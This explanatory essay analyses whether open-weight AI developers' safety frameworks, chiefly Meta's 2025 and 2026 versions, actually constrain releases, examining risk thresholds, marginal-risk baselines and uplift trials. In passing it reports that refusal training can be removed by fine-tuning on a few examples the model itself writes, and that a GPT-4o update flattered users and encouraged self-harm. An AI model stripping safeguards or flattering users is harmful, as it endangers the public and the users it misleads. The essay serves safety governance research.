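# Do open-weight developers' safety frameworks constrain them? The criticisms, the replies and the proposed fixes

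## Open-weight models and the safety frameworks written for them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a developer adjusts during training, and a copy of them is in effect a copy of the model. Meta in the United States, Mistral AI in France and Z.AI in China have all published open-weight models. Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access to its models, and OpenAI has done both. Some of the companies that publish weights have also published a safety framework, a document that sets out what would make a model too dangerous to build or release and what the developer will do in that event. People disagree about whether these frameworks constrain developers, and much of the disagreement depends on what happens to a model once its weights are public.

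### What a download allows

People often call these models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer the narrower term "open-weight", because most developers do not release the training data and training code along with the weights. This matters for science, since nobody can reproduce the training without the data and code. It matters less for safety, since people can run and alter a model without them.

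A company that sells access to a model through its own servers can screen each request and answer with a separate filter, watch for patterns of abuse and close the accounts of customers who break its rules. It can do none of this when people run the model on their own hardware. Developers can release a filter alongside the weights, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools valuable in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. But users can leave the filter out, and then the only protection left is whatever the developer trained into the weights, chiefly the tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

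A model's tendency to refuse can also be removed, usually by fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing the training on new examples of one's own choosing. Researchers have tried to make models resist this, but an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites work in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse their techniques. Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker need not even collect the examples, because the original model will write them if prompted the right way. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open-weight image generators are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

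Most people who download a model could not remove its safeguards themselves, but one competent team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues reply that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to serve and fine-tune that misuse at the frontier should stay concentrated among well-resourced actors. A stripped version of a very large model is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it, but their argument is less reassuring for small models, whose stripped versions spread easily.

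The developer of a closed model can withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back, so a mistaken release cannot be corrected.

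Openness also has benefits. Outside researchers could do safety work on a near-frontier model because the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1, and hospitals or firms with sensitive data can run an open model without sending anything to a third party. But the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026); Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model is therefore likely to appear in a downloadable one within about a year, unless the developer decides not to release it.

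### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one that September, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year with a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), written for an industry body to which Meta, Google and OpenAI belong, describes the common design as an "if-then" structure. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must add certain protections or wait. This design is attractive because nobody has to settle in advance when the ability will arrive, or whether it will. The company spends little on safeguards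 that it does not yet need, and it has a rule ready if it does come to need them.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which turned the practice of a few companies into an international promise. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France early in 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how the company had arrived at them, and describe what it would do on reaching one. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, and much of the later criticism depends on this provision.

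Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai (now Z.AI) signed the Seoul text. All three publish weights, yet the text has no separate rule for doing so. Signatories voluntarily promised to protect unreleased weights and to consider the context of deployment when judging risk, but left the rest to each company. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

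Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai also joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. By December 2025, METR had found published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine stated conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management now in use, but rates their effectiveness as uncertain, partly because no standard outside audit exists. California's Senate Bill 53 makes part of the commitment law by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

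Meta has published two safety frameworks. The *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) appeared on 3 February 2025, days before the summit in France; the surviving text is version 1.1. It sorted models into three risk levels, Moderate, High and Critical. Meta could release a Moderate model, would hold back a High one until mitigations had lowered the risk to Moderate, and would stop developing a Critical one. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is version 2 and dated 7 April 2026, keeps the three labels but changes the conditions for each and the measures that follow. A criticism of the 2025 framework may therefore not apply to the 2026 one.

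Both of Meta's documents cover closed and open releases. Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.AI and at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote theirs for open weights only. They observe that the usual protocols assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll a release back, which an open-weight developer cannot do. They propose judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make of it through retraining, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model. Their framework places each model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer releases a green model in full, releases a yellow one in stages or to vetted users, and suspends the release of a red one. However, this is advice to the field, and Z.AI does not promise in it to treat any particular model this way.

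### The five parts of a framework

A framework must first define which models it covers. The Seoul signatories covered only frontier AI, which they defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and Meta adopted the same limit in 2025. Tse and colleagues also include models that approach the frontier in dangerous areas. This definition fails if a developer can keep releasing models a few months behind the leaders without the framework's rules ever applying.

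The frameworks then list the risks they cover. In the policies that METR compared, the most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, the large-scale and devastating harms it wants to prevent, and for each outcome it describes threat scenarios, the ways somebody could bring it about. One outcome in the 2025 framework is the fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. Its threat scenario follows an attack from the first infiltration to the theft of the victim's most valuable secrets, at far less than the black-market price of such services. In 2026 Meta added loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot regain the ability to do so. A framework requires nothing for a risk it does not list, however severe.

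A threshold is the level of danger at which a developer's obligations begin. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds, which developers apply in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks abilities that could lead to extreme harm if a company released the model without further safeguards. Anthropic set one at models that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate scientific education to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. A deployment threshold then sets how low the safeguards must bring the remaining risk. Companies often express either threshold in terms of uplift, meaning the improvement in someone's chance of completing a harmful task. Uplift has to be measured against a baseline, such as the tools of a fixed past year or everything already available, including other companies' models. If the baseline is everything already available, the company counts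 only the marginal risk, meaning the risk its own release adds. A threshold doesn't constrain a developer if no plausible model could reach it, or if its wording makes it impossible to test whether a model has.

Mitigations are the safeguards that a developer must apply once a model has crossed the threshold. Open-weight developers have few to choose from, since customer checks, server-side filters and account monitoring don't apply to a downloaded model. The most promising measure is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because users cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. In one experiment that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes, a model trained without text on biological hazards resisted relearning the subject more than ten times as well as models that had received safety training afterwards. But results vary. Casper and colleagues note that a filtering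 attempt on gpt-oss had little effect, and a user can always give the model the missing documents when using it. The mitigation part of a framework fails if it lets a developer count a safeguard as sufficient even though the first person to retrain the model can remove it.

Last, a person or committee has to assign the risk level, judge whether the mitigations are adequate and sign the release. At Meta, this was an unnamed leadership team under the 2025 framework, and under the 2026 framework it is the Chief AI Officer together with a Director of Alignment and Risk. The Seoul signatories had agreed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, when defining their thresholds, but they kept the decisions for themselves. Even a strict framework fails to constrain a developer if the executives who want the release are also the only judges of whether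 the threshold applies.

### When a framework counts as a constraint

A framework constrains its developer if it causes the developer to stop, delay or change a model that it would otherwise have released. Even one more round of safety training would count if the framework was the reason for it, and the developer need not ever abandon a model for good.

Frameworks of this general design appear able to change what a company does, at least when the company keeps control of the weights. Several companies announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and colleagues name Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers of closed models that reported nearing critical thresholds.

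The open-weight case that comes closest to a constraint is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk that the model could help attackers as well as defenders, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings, then widened access and opened a paid interface, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This delayed the release of the weights, but it is harder to call it a constraint, because a cautious company without a framework could have done the same. Tse and colleagues mention no rule that required Z.AI to release the model in stages, and their own framework came out after the release.

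The "because of it" part of the test is hard to check, since outsiders rarely know what a developer would have done without the framework. A framework might also affect a model during development, for example if engineers filter the training data because they expect a threshold to catch the model later. The developer would not announce this, so the public record would look the same as if nobody consulted the framework. An empty record is therefore, on its own, only weak evidence that a framework has no effect. The framework's wording can be stronger evidence, but only against it. If no model that the company might realistically build could trigger the rules, they cannot be the reason it held anything back.

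## Whether any model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the Critical level, at which development had to stop, only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the threat scenarios on Meta's list. Within days of publication, critics questioned what this condition meant and whether any model would ever meet it. Meta's wording supports several readings of "uniquely", and the same model could be Critical under some of them but not others.

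### How a model became Critical

In 2025, Meta listed six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons, with eight threat scenarios leading to them. For each scenario, it identified enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need to carry it out. Meta's example for an automated break-in to a corporate network was the ability to solve complex hacking-competition challenges as reliably as a professional.

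Meta planned to test an early version of each model for these skills. If the model did not have all of them to a sufficient degree, training would continue. Meta left its experts to judge what was "sufficient", because it believed that current tests could not support a fixed score. If the model did have all the skills, Meta would run further tests to see whether it uniquely enabled the scenario. Meta would also ask whether safeguards could control the risk "in the proposed deployment context". A model was Critical only if it uniquely enabled a scenario and safeguards could not control the risk.

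Some readers noticed in February 2025 that the condition about safeguards made the halt easier to avoid. Meta could avoid having to stop, without changing the model, by planning a narrower deployment, such as a hosted service or a tool for a few dozen employees. The narrower deployment would be safer for the public, but the halt applied only if Meta could propose no deployment that it considered safe.

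Meta defined the other condition, uniqueness, in an appendix. A uniquely enabling model is "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and a model meets the Critical threshold if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

### The chance with the model and without it

Applying this definition requires comparing two futures. Let P₁ be the chance that the scenario occurs within some period if the company releases the model, and P₀ the chance that it occurs if the company holds the model back and everything else stays the same. Releasing the model adds P₁ − P₀ to the risk.

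Taken literally, "would not occur without this particular model" requires P₀ to be zero. Suppose a model raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 30%. The attack could still have occurred without the model, so the model fails the literal test even though it made the attack thirty times as likely. Nobody can show that a serious attack has no chance of happening by other means, so on this reading no model could be Critical.

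A more sensible reading is based on the share of attacks that depend on the model. If every attack that would have happened anyway still happens, this share is (P₁ − P₀)/P₁. In the example it is 29 in 30, or about 97%, and most people would accept that such a model is an "essential controlling factor". Meta never stated how large the share must be.

Even the generous reading has a defect, because the share of successes a model accounts for does not show how much risk it adds. In one of Meta's scenarios, a well-resourced group of highly skilled people produces a dangerous biological agent, and such a group might succeed unaided. A model that raises its chance from 20% to 30% accounts for only a third of the successes, so it is hardly essential. A model that raises some other group's chance from 0.1% to 3% accounts for 97% of them and would count as unique, although it adds less than a third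 as much risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, which avoids this mistake. It gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Meta's scenario descriptions can also make the test surprisingly easy to meet. Its fraud scenario requires automated scams "for significantly less than the cost of services on the black market". If nobody can yet run scams at that price, P₀ is zero by definition, and the first model that makes it possible uniquely enables the scenario. One reader concluded in February 2025 that almost any saving of money or time would therefore make a model Critical, leaving nothing for the High level to cover. The "uniquely enable" test is thus nearly impossible to meet if the event is defined as "a large fraud", but fairly easy to meet if it is defined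 as "a large fraud at this price".

The detail in the scenarios partly answers one early objection. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published by the American advocacy group the Center for AI Policy three days after the document it criticises, questioned whether a model would still be unique if a small group of human experts could design the same bioweapon. In several scenarios it would, because Meta specified that the attackers have low or moderate skill or that the attack is fully automated, and an attack by experts working by hand would not match that description. The objection still applies to the scenarios about highly skilled groups.

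Actual attacks are no easier to classify. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage operation. A state-sponsored group presumably has people who can break into networks themselves, so the operation may not be one that "would not occur without" the model. The criminal probably did need an AI agent, but another company's agent might have worked just as well.

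### Two models with the same ability

The Center for AI Policy also asked whether a model still counts as unique if another model would enable the same scenario. Meta's definition refers to "this particular model", which suggests that it does not.

Suppose that models A and B can each raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 30%, and that an attacker who has one gains nothing from the other. If both are available, removing either one leaves the chance at 30%, because the attacker can use the other. Neither model "uniquely enables" the attack, yet together they have added 29 percentage points to its chance. The same problem arises in law when two separate fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. If the court asks of each fire separately only whether the house would have survived without it, nobody is responsible.

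Whether a model can meet Meta's test depends on the order of release. If A comes out when nothing comparable exists, the chance goes from 1% to 30%, and A can meet the test. When B follows, the chance is already 30%, so B cannot meet it. The test therefore constrains a developer at the frontier but not one a few months behind, as open-weight developers usually are. B might still have been too dangerous to release under the High threshold, which concerned uplift, but Meta would not have had to stop developing it.

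If every developer obeyed such a rule, A could not be released, because it would be the first. B would then be the first and could not be released either, so the chance would stay at 1%. The rule fails only when a developer ignores it or has never adopted it. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues noted that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published a framework nor promised to. A single release by such a developer removes the constraint that a framework built on uniqueness places on all the others.

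*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the models they expect from competitors, as well as those already released, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

Two models may also be dangerous only when used together. Suppose that A can plan an attack but not carry it out, that B can carry it out but not plan it, and that the chance of an attack rises from 1% to 30% only if an attacker has both. Removing either model would then make the attack far less likely. But Meta's tests would probably have missed this, because Meta assessed uniqueness only for models that had all the enabling capabilities. The Center for AI Policy objected to this requirement, arguing that a model that helps with one important step would not meet the threshold. That is true of the Critical level, but Meta's High level did cover a model that greatly improved an attacker's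 performance on a single key task.

### Whether a guarded model counts

The two-model example assumes that attackers can use both models equally well. But suppose A is a closed model whose owner filters requests and bans suspicious customers, while B is a download with no effective safeguards. If A's safeguards work fairly well, attackers might get only enough help from it to raise the chance from 1% to 3%. Whether B "uniquely enables" a catastrophe then depends on whether it is compared with what A could do without its safeguards or with what attackers can actually get from A. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column uses the generous reading of "uniquely".

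| What exists before the release of B | Chance without B | Chance with B | Added by B | Does B "uniquely enable" the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | 1% | 30% | 29 points | Yes |
| An open-weight model with the same ability | 30% | 30% | 0 points | No |
| A guarded closed model, counted by what attackers can get from it | 3% | 30% | 27 points | Yes |
| A guarded closed model, counted by what it could do unguarded | 30% | 30% | 0 points | No |

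If all of a guarded closed model's abilities count as already available, the Critical level would hardly apply to open-weight developers who trail the closed frontier, because they would almost never be the first to reach a dangerous ability. If only the abilities that attackers can get from the guarded model count, the level applies to the first company to publish weights with a dangerous ability, even if closed models have had that ability for a year. Some readers in February 2025 feared that Meta would point to a danger in a competitor's closed model to justify publishing a similar model openly.

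Several passages in the 2025 framework favour the stricter answer because they concern what people can get hold of. Meta said its tests would take into account the tools a particular attacker might seek to use, and that it might consider the attacker's money and access to equipment. But the definition of "uniquely enabling" does not mention access, and nothing else in the document would have prevented Meta's leadership from choosing the lenient answer.

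The lenient answer also doesn't account for how the comparison may change after release. Suppose that Meta had released B because A already existed, and that A's owner then withdrew A or repaired its safeguards. The chance of an attack would stay at 30%, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies of B, whereas without B it would fall back towards 1%. B would have added nothing to the risk on the day of its release but up to 29 percentage points later. A test that compares the risk with and without the model only on the day of release will therefore underestimate the risk from an open-weight model whenever the alternative is a closed one.

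Another clause made the problem worse. Meta's framework included only outcomes that were "net new", meaning that nobody could currently bring them about, at the scale or cost described, with existing tools and resources. Meta also said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. Once a rival's model made an outcome possible, that outcome was no longer net new, and Meta could have removed it. No Meta model, however capable, could then be rated Critical for enabling it.

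### The search for further barriers

A model that met the test did not necessarily remain Critical. Meta argued that a threat scenario is one essential step on a longer path to catastrophe, so a model might enable the scenario while other barriers still protected the public. Meta would therefore pause development, apply safeguards to bring the risk down to Moderate if it could, and hold a new threat-modelling exercise to look for remaining barriers. If the experts found one, Meta would add it to the framework as another threat scenario and score the model again. If they found none, development would stay on hold until the company had adequate safeguards.

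In one of the biological scenarios, small cells of people with low or moderate skills carry out complex laboratory protocols. Suppose a model uniquely enables this. Meta pauses development, and its experts conclude that such a cell still could not obtain the materials. Meta then adds a scenario about obtaining materials and tests the model against it. If the model does not enable that scenario, it can move down to High in the new version of the framework, and development can resume.

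Re-scoring a model as High loosened the halt on its development but gave Meta no new permission to publish its weights, because Meta still had to hold back High models. This procedure was therefore less permissive than it appears, though weakening a rule just as a model triggers it looks bad.

But the rule was a weak way to halt development. Meta set no limit on how often it could repeat the search, and it described the path to a catastrophe as extremely complex, with many elements outside the model. Experts looking for another barrier on such a path will usually find one. The procedure also fits badly with the rest of the document, because the Critical threshold refers to scenarios that are "potentially sufficient to produce a catastrophic outcome". If a scenario is sufficient, no further barrier should remain once a model has enabled it.

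Meta's reasoning also contains a more serious mistake. Meta wrote that if its model does not uniquely enable a scenario, the model cannot be used to bring about the catastrophe, because an essential part of the path is still a barrier. This is true if the model is not unique because it lacks the ability. But it may also not be unique because a second model has the same ability, and then the barrier has already gone. In the example with A and B, Meta would have tested B, found that it was not unique and concluded that the public was still protected, although the chance of an attack had risen to 30%.

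### The case for asking what a model adds

Defenders can reply that the comparison is sound. A company deciding whether to release B should compare what will happen if it does with what will happen if it does not. If A is already available to everyone, holding B back leaves the chance of an attack at 30% and deprives people of B's benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports this reasoning for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and recommends that thresholds usually refer to the increase in risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise considers a focus on added risk sensible in general. Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning to open weights, proposing the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for releases that exceed the closed frontier and much lighter checks for releases well below it. On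 this view, a trailing developer should have fewer duties because its releases add less risk.

One objection is that nobody reasons this way about other dangers. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* imagines a laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month, and argues that it should not feel better because others are careless too. Comparing the risk with and without the laboratory supports the same conclusion. If a second laboratory independently runs the same risk, the monthly chance of a pandemic rises from 1% to 1.99%, so each laboratory adds almost its whole share. By contrast, a second model that gives an attacker the same help as the first does not add to the danger, and a company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing only for dangers of this kind.

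The reply is therefore a good answer about one company's decision, taking other companies' decisions as given. But a threshold is a rule that a company announces in advance, and the Seoul signatories were supposed to adopt such rules together. For a group of companies, the relevant comparison is between a world with both A and B and a world with neither, a difference of 29 points. Jackson and colleagues make a related criticism of safety frameworks in general. If companies compare each new model with earlier AI systems, and not with what people could do without AI, growing potential for harm starts to look like acceptable progress. Tse and colleagues accept the comparison with earlier systems, but concede that making it at the time of release does not settle how much harm a model could do later.

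Meta's reasons for basing thresholds on outcomes are better than its reasons for the word "uniquely". Meta argued that the same ability can serve good and bad purposes, so a threshold triggered by the ability alone would hold back useful models that endanger nobody. Abilities also change quickly, whereas the disasters companies want to prevent stay much the same. Meta also expected that starting from outcomes would help it concentrate on the most urgent dangers and spend less effort on theoretical ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) repeated parts of this case four days after Meta published its framework and called the approach a promising compromise. This is not independent support, since Meta belongs to the forum and the brief cites Meta's announcement as its example.

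Jackson and colleagues see a drawback in Meta's approach: a company that watches for scenarios such as the complete takeover of a fully patched network, which they considered unlikely when they wrote, may miss gradual improvements in more common kinds of attack. They credit Meta with some precision, such as its reference to software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find.

None of these reasons requires uniqueness. A company can start from outcomes and then assess how much a model helps someone cause them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes outcome-based thresholds this way, with levels that rise in proportion to the model's usefulness for a threat scenario.

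### What remained of the phrase in 2026

Meta made roughly this change in its 2026 framework. It kept the outcomes and, according to its change log, replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the primary standard for both High and Critical models. Meta defines a substantial contribution as being "a material factor" in an outcome, and a model can be a material factor even if another model would have served equally well. Meta announced the new framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and called it "more rigorous", which is fair on this point.

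Two less conspicuous changes matter as much. An outcome now counts as net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's model can no longer stop an outcome from counting. The cyber scenarios likewise compare an attack's cost or speed with what would be feasible without frontier AI. In the example, B's starting point is now 1%, the same as A's, and B no longer benefits from coming second. Meta also dropped the procedure for re-scoring Critical models and now describes its scenarios as attempts to cover the whole path to an outcome.

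The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one of the two conditions for the Critical level. A model is Critical if its continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if its deployment could uniquely enable one and the company cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context. Meta says the second condition includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot estimate or bound, which is broader than anything in the 2025 text. Meta has also cut the sentence about a scenario that "would not occur without this particular model" from the definition of "uniquely enable", leaving only the "essential controlling factor". That removes the literal reading under which no model could ever qualify. Meta still does not say whether a guarded closed model with the same ability would prevent an open-weight release from being unique, but this matters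 much less now, because a model that is not unique can still be High or Critical for its substantial contribution.

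## The bar for releasing weights and what a model is compared with

Meta's 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model's weights from the High level, which it labelled "Do not release", although much of the debate concerned the level above, Critical. A model was High if it gave "significant uplift towards execution of a threat scenario", which Meta explained as significantly better performance on the key capabilities or tasks behind a catastrophic outcome.

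A model can provide that kind of help without being unique and without carrying out an entire attack. So even if no model could ever have been rated Critical, some might still have been rated High, and anyone who thinks the release bar could never have been reached needs a separate argument. The best one concerns what Meta compared its models with.

### Whether High and Critical differed

A commenter on *meta frontier ai framework*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that almost any saving of money or time would make a model Critical, leaving nothing for the High level. The commenter suspected that the two levels were "a distinction without a difference" and gave the example of biological weapons, which attackers can already make, as the anthrax attacks showed.

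The argument works best for Meta's cyber scenarios, which mention prices or speed. Most of the biological scenarios describe the attackers' skills and resources but not cost, so a small saving does not create a new scenario. A model may also improve one part of an attack without being able to carry out the whole attack. For example, a model that writes more persuasive scam messages but cannot move the stolen money gives uplift towards the fraud scenario without enabling it, which is the case High was written for. The dispute hardly matters for the release of weights, because Meta would have held the model back at either level. If the commenter is right, the framework was stricter about development than Meta probably intended.

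The wording also left a gap that could make the bar laxer. Meta defined a High model as one that "does not enable execution of any threat scenario" and a Critical model as one that uniquely enables such a scenario. A model fitted neither definition if it enabled a whole scenario that a rival's model also enabled. Meta would presumably have treated such a model as at least High, but the text did not require this. Meta also said it would consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release any model below Critical. If that applied to High models, the "Do not release" rule was less absolute than it sounded.

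### How a dangerous model could miss the High level

The Center for AI Policy's objection to the word "all" applies more strongly to Meta's testing procedure than to its definition of High. For the scenario in which small groups with little skill master complex chemical or biological work, Meta's examples of enabling capabilities were graduate-level scientific knowledge, PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and the ability to explain technical material to laypeople. A model that had the knowledge and could explain it, but fell short of PhD-level proficiency, might still help a novice enough to count as High, yet it would not have triggered the further tests.

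The procedure makes sense for Critical, since a model that lacks an essential skill cannot execute the scenario alone. It makes less sense for High, because an attacker may supply the missing skill or get it from another tool. Meta could still test a model more closely for other reasons. It would compare each model with a "reference class" of similar models, and it might run uplift studies where the comparison suggested a need. It also promised red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results, once a model reached "certain levels" of cyber, chemical or biological ability, but it did not publish those levels.

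The second difficulty is how Meta defined an uplift study, an experiment that compares people attempting a task with a model to a control group attempting it without. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always show. In Meta's definition, the control group has "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models", so the study measures only how far the new model is ahead of models that people can already use. If a rival's model is equally good, the expected uplift is zero, however dangerous both may be. The LessWrong post listed this among several loopholes, noting that Meta could deploy a model if an existing one, as deployed by its owner, was similarly dangerous.

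According to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 comparison of biological thresholds, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021. Amazon, like Meta, used whatever was publicly available at the time of testing.

The third difficulty came from the "net new" criterion, under which Meta could drop an outcome once a rival's model had made it achievable. The High level referred to uplift towards the scenarios on Meta's list, so uplift towards a dropped outcome would also have stopped counting in release decisions. A trailing developer's uplift already looks small when the control group can use existing AI models, but dropping the outcome would leave no scenario to run the trial on.

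### Six small releases

An invented example shows why the comparison group matters. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of success in a given year, and a company's rule bars any release that would raise that chance by more than 2 percentage points. The company releases six models, one after another, and each raises the chance by 1.5 points.

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Rise since the previous release | Rise above the original 1% |
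|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 1.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 7.0% | 8.5% | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 6 | 8.5% | 10.0% | 1.5 points | 9.0 points |

If the company compares each model with the world on the day of release, all six pass, and the chance of a successful attack grows tenfold without anyone breaking the rule. If it compares each model with the original 1%, the rule allows the first but bars the second, and the chance stays at 2.5%.

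A single model that raised the chance from 1% to 10% would fail under either comparison. The moving comparison therefore favours frequent small releases over occasional large ones, though the public ends up equally exposed. The six models could also come from six companies, each of which could truthfully say it had added only 1.5 points. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost". As general resources improve, each new model's relative effect may look constant or even shrink, which can hide a dangerous rise in what the models can do.

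If the weights are open, a company that notices the total only after the sixth release cannot bring it back down.

### The case against leaving existing models out

But a fixed baseline can block models whose release would add no risk. If a developer with no framework has already published models that raised the chance from 1% to 10%, a second company's equally capable model still appears to add 9 points when measured against the original 1%. The rule would block that model and every later one of the same ability. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a fixed baseline may be too inflexible to last, and treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

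This reply works against a rule that bars releases by the fixed comparison alone, but it doesn't justify Meta's comparison group. "Existing AI models" could include a closed model with its filters switched off, which ordinary attackers cannot get. A trial whose control group used such a model would miss the risk that an unguarded open-weight release adds. The reply also doesn't apply to the six releases, since each did add something.

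### What Meta changed and what it left

In the 2026 framework, "net new" now leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison. The baseline therefore rises as ordinary tools improve, for instance if laboratory equipment gets cheaper, but not when another chatbot is released. In the example, if only AI has changed, the starting point for deciding whether an outcome belongs on the list stays at 1% through all six releases.

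Meta did not make the same change to its uplift studies, where the control group still has "existing AI models", the same wording as in 2025. So Meta chooses its outcomes by imagining a world without general-purpose AI, but may then measure uplift against people who have it. A model as good as its rivals could be relevant to an outcome on the list and still show no uplift in Meta's trial. The change log mentions neither the new wording of "net new" nor the old wording of the uplift definition, so the mismatch may be an oversight. Deleting "and existing AI models" would remove most of the mismatch.

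How much the mismatch matters depends on the weight Meta gives to such trials, which are only one kind of evidence about whether a model could substantially contribute to an outcome. In biology, Meta says it will also compare models with human experts where it can. Meta has also dropped the requirement that a model show "all" the enabling capabilities before closer testing. It now describes its first tests as sensitive detectors, and a model that reaches their performance thresholds gets a broader assessment. Meta may also examine what an attacker could do by dividing a task between its model and others, but it does not promise to.

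### The laboratory trial of 2025

Even with the right comparison group, somebody has to measure the difference. In 2025 Meta set no numerical measure of uplift, as with enabling capabilities. It left the assessment to experts, and senior managers gave final approval. The Frontier Model Forum found that every company's threshold relied on an adjective such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which each developer had to interpret for itself.

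*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial in a physical laboratory of whether AI models help novices do biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with a firewall blocking known AI tools. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They were told what each task should achieve but had no instructors or protocols. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, which together model building a virus from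 its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, because there were only nine successes in total. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

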